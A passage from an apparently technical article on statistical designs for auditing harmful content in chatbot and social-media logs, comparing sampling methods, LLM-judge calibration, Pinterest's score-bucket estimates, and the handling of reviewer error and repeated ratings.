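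The "you" bias also appeared on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in dialogues between people and chatbots, where Haiku flagged safe turns about equally often with and without the word. An auditor who checked only for this bias would have missed that Haiku's labels for the dialogues still led to different estimates from the human labels. With the human labels, the share of unsafe turns rose by 1.02 points with each turn of a dialogue, and an unsafe turn made the next one 1.21 times as likely to be unsafe. With Haiku's labels, the rise was 0.52 points and the ratio was 0.86, so one unsafe turn seemed to make another less likely.

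### Simulated audits

Because people had labelled every item in these collections, Yue could simulate audits and compare their results with those from the full set of human labels. The seven data sets included a 5% sample of the news comments and 78,874 turns from the chatbot dialogues. Each simulated audit used some of the human labels and calculated a 95% interval for a trend, such as how toxicity changes with the depth of a reply or the length of a thread. Yue ran 500 audits for each design and budget, across 55 combinations of labeller and data set.

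The table shows the average coverage (with the worst case in parentheses) and typical width of the trend intervals at budgets of 1,000 to 8,000 labels. The coverage figures also include trends in each labeller's false alarms.

| Design | Coverage, 250 labels | Coverage, 1,000 to 8,000 labels | Width relative to Threadsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform reads, human labels only | 90% (59%) | 94% (80%) | 2.0 |
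| Uniform reads with PPI++ | 89% (55%) | 94% (68%) | 1.6 |
| Uniform reads with DSL | 93% (79%) | 94% (87%) | 1.3 |
| Strata with Neyman allocation | 93% (69%) | 95% (89%) | 1.3 |
| Active inference | 94% (85%) | 95% (82%) | 1.2 |
| Threadsafe | 95% (92%) | 95% (92%) | 1.0 |
| Calibrated judge scores, no correction | 21% (0%) | 9% (0%) | not compared |

Threadsafe is Yue's own design. It spends a tenth of the budget on a pilot and uses those labels to train a model that predicts the human label from the judge's score, several cheap classifiers and the item's place in the conversation. It then buys the other labels in four waves and retrains the model before each one. If g is the predicted chance that a human would call an item harmful, the item's chance of selection is proportional to its weight in the trend times

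√(g(1 − g)).

This resembles the square-root rule for importance sampling, but the correction changes the chance of sampling items that are likely to be harmful. An item that is 99% likely to be harmful has the same chance of being sampled as one that is 1% likely, because the model already predicts both labels almost perfectly. Under the square-root rule, its chance would be about ten times as high.

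Two safeguards protect against a bad model. At least a tenth of each wave is sampled uniformly, and the program pulls uncertain predictions towards 50%, so that a model trained on a few hundred labels can't cause part of the data to be ignored. Removing the second safeguard kept the intervals about the same width but lowered the worst coverage from 92% to 86%. Yue also tested judges built to give misleading scores, including one whose scores were correct near the start of a thread and reversed further down. Threadsafe's average coverage stayed above 95% in these tests.

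The uniform designs did badly mainly on trends that depend heavily on comments in small threads, which a small uniform sample rarely includes. DSL used the same kind of prediction model as Threadsafe, so its wider intervals show how much precision is lost by randomly choosing which comments to read. About 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no trend.

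These results only partly apply to rare harms. Yue estimated prevalence as a byproduct, and the intervals' coverage was close to 95%. But at least 7.5% of the items in every data set were positive, so 250 random labels contained around 19 positives or more. In the invented log, 250 random labels would include a positive at most a quarter of the time, and intervals based on the normal curve would fail as they do for any tiny count.

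Corrections can also make an auditor miss real effects when the auditor wants a yes-or-no conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 language models to redo 37 labelling tasks from social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. DSL and a related method brought false discoveries down to the intended rate, but increased the share of real effects that went undetected by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the rate of false discoveries was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and machine labels without a correction. The models are now old, but the trade-off between false discoveries and missed effects comes from the small number of human labels, which a better model doesn't change.

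### Scores calibrated once and used everywhere

The last row of the table describes a method that many companies would find natural. The auditor takes a random sample, works out what share of items at each judge score is really harmful, and applies those shares to the rest of the log. This is post-stratification when used to estimate prevalence across the whole log, and it works. It fails for trends because items with the same score can have different rates of harm in different parts of the log. More labels narrow the interval around the wrong value, so coverage had fallen to 5% by 8,000 labels.

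Pinterest uses this approach on purpose, to compare versions of its product. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe a system that has run since January 2026 and covers about 100 experiments a day. A classifier gives every image a score for some type of content, and the program sorts the scores into buckets. A language model's labels from the daily prevalence sample show how common that content is in each bucket. For any group of users, the estimate is then

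Σ (share of the group's views in bucket b) × (prevalence in bucket b).

This is the synthetic estimate with score buckets in place of topics. It needs no new labels for each experiment, so the team can measure more than 20 times as many groups with the same labelling budget. In about 300 checks, the 95% interval contained the estimate from fresh language-model labels 92% of the time. The fresh estimates also have sampling error, so even a perfect system would score somewhat below 95%. The language model's consistent mistakes would affect both estimates, so the checks would not reveal them.

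In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out images with high scores for either of two types of content. The estimated reductions were 19% and 24% using fresh labels, and 27% and 36% using the calibrated scores. Both methods showed a clear reduction, but the score-based estimates were about 40% to 50% larger. Some of the gap may be noise. Filtering by the same score that the estimate relies on also makes estimation harder, because it changes which items remain at each score.

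The system can detect small changes by comparing two groups every day. In another experiment, a single round of fresh labels showed no significant difference, but the treated group's scores were lower day after day, by about 4% on average, and a test on the daily differences was highly significant. Such a test shows that the scores changed, but it can't show that the content did, because a calibration error would push the difference in the same direction every day.

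Xu and colleagues found that one calibration works well across countries but not across subjects. At the same score, an image about art and one about home decor can have different chances of being AI-generated. Similarly, conversations with two AI models could have different chances of being harmful at the same score. Suppose that an auditor divides the invented log into flagged and unflagged conversations, with harm rates of 4% and 0.02%, and that a new model's style raises the flagged share from 2% to 3%. The estimate rises from 0.10% to 0.14% whether or not the new model is more harmful. The auditor therefore needs to recalibrate for each new model, using labels from that model's conversations.

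### When the reviewers are wrong

The calculations so far assume human labels are correct, but the formula for the measured rate also applies to human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer has 90% recall and wrongly labels one harmless conversation in a thousand as harmful. In 2,000 random reads, this reviewer will on average find 1.8 harmful conversations and wrongly flag 2.0 harmless ones. The estimate averages 0.19%, the same as for the judge with those error rates.

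Stratified samples can make this worse. When the auditor reads 437 flagged and 1,563 unflagged conversations, the unflagged ones contain 0.3 harmful conversations on average, but reviewers would mistakenly mark about 1.6 harmless ones as harmful, so most of the "missed harm" would be reviewer error. Each of these mistakes adds 627 conversations to the estimate.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared the labels of a single trained reviewer, and the majority vote of three, with test sets whose labels experts had decided. In two policy areas, the majority found 3.3 and 2.8 percentage points more of the violations than the single reviewer, and its false positive rate was 1.9 and 1.3 points lower. The single reviewer therefore wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the harmless items in the first area. In a random sample with a prevalence of 0.1%, that rate would produce about 19 false flags for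 every real violation, although a random sample probably has fewer borderline items than a test set. On the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, three language-model votes came within 1.8 and 0.6 points of a single human. Using three humans instead of one raised the score by 3.4 and 2.7 points.

Labels sometimes differ without any being mistaken, because reviewers see different information or understand the rule differently. In Yue's data, raters judged each news comment without seeing the comment it replied to, and they called 7.2% of one set of replies toxic. Another group, who saw both comments, called 1.2% of the same replies toxic. This sixfold drop with added context is larger than most changes an auditor would be trying to detect. Pinterest's experts also find that false positives are rarely innocent and usually fall close to the policy's boundary.

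### Second readings or new conversations

Each second reading uses time that could go to a new conversation. Let q_i be the share of qualified reviewers who would call conversation i harmful, and suppose that the auditor wants the average of q_i over the log. With B readings in all and k per conversation, the sample contains B/k conversations. The average of k labels for one conversation has variance V + U/k, where V measures how much q_i differs between conversations and U is the average of q_i(1 − q_i), which measures disagreement about the same conversation. Dividing by the number of conversations gives

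variance = (k × V + U)/B.

The variance is smallest at k = 1, when each conversation is read once. However much reviewers disagree, reading a new conversation improves the precision of this average at least as much as reading an old one a second time. For example, suppose that 80% of reviewers would call each of 1,250 conversations in the log harmful, and that none would call the rest harmful. Reading 1,000 conversations twice gives a variance about 80% higher than reading 2,000 once.

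Yue's audits support the same conclusion. With a fixed number of comments, one rater per comment gave intervals 1.53 times as wide as using every rater's vote, and a majority of three gave intervals 1.16 times as wide. But a majority of three needs three times as many ratings. If the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size as usual, using those ratings to label three times as many comments once each would bring 1.53 down to about 0.88. Starting with three raters and adding two more if they disagreed gave intervals 1.07 times as wide, with an average of 3.6 ratings per comment.

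However, these options don't all measure the same thing, because a single rating estimates how often a random reviewer objects, while a majority vote estimates how often most reviewers do. The choice changed the results for the news comments. With single ratings, a reply to a toxic comment was 1.63 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one. The ratio rose to 2.10 with a majority of three and 2.39 with all the raters. Auditors who want to compare two periods need to use the same number of ratings per item in both.

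When harm is rare, an auditor can remove most false alarms with little extra reading by having every conversation read once and the positives read by two more people, then keeping those that at least two of the three call harmful. In the example of 2,000 random reads, about four conversations are positive, so this adds about eight readings. If reviewers make mistakes independently, false alarms fall from 2.0 to almost zero, while recall drops only from 90% to 89%. The method is less decisive for borderline conversations. If half of all reviewers would call a conversation harmful, it has a 75% chance of being kept once the first reader has flagged it. The auditor can settle such cases only by making the definition of harm more precise.

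Rereading the negatives is a poor use of time. They contain 0.2 missed harmful conversations on average, so rereading 200 of them would find one about 2% of the time. A better way to measure the reviewers' recall is to add 100 conversations already confirmed as harmful to their queue without telling them. If recall is 90%, this estimates it with a standard error of three points. The estimate is probably slightly too high, because somebody had already recognised the harm in each of those conversations. But overstating recall by five points would change the estimated prevalence by only about 5%, and with 2,000 reads the sampling error is many times larger.
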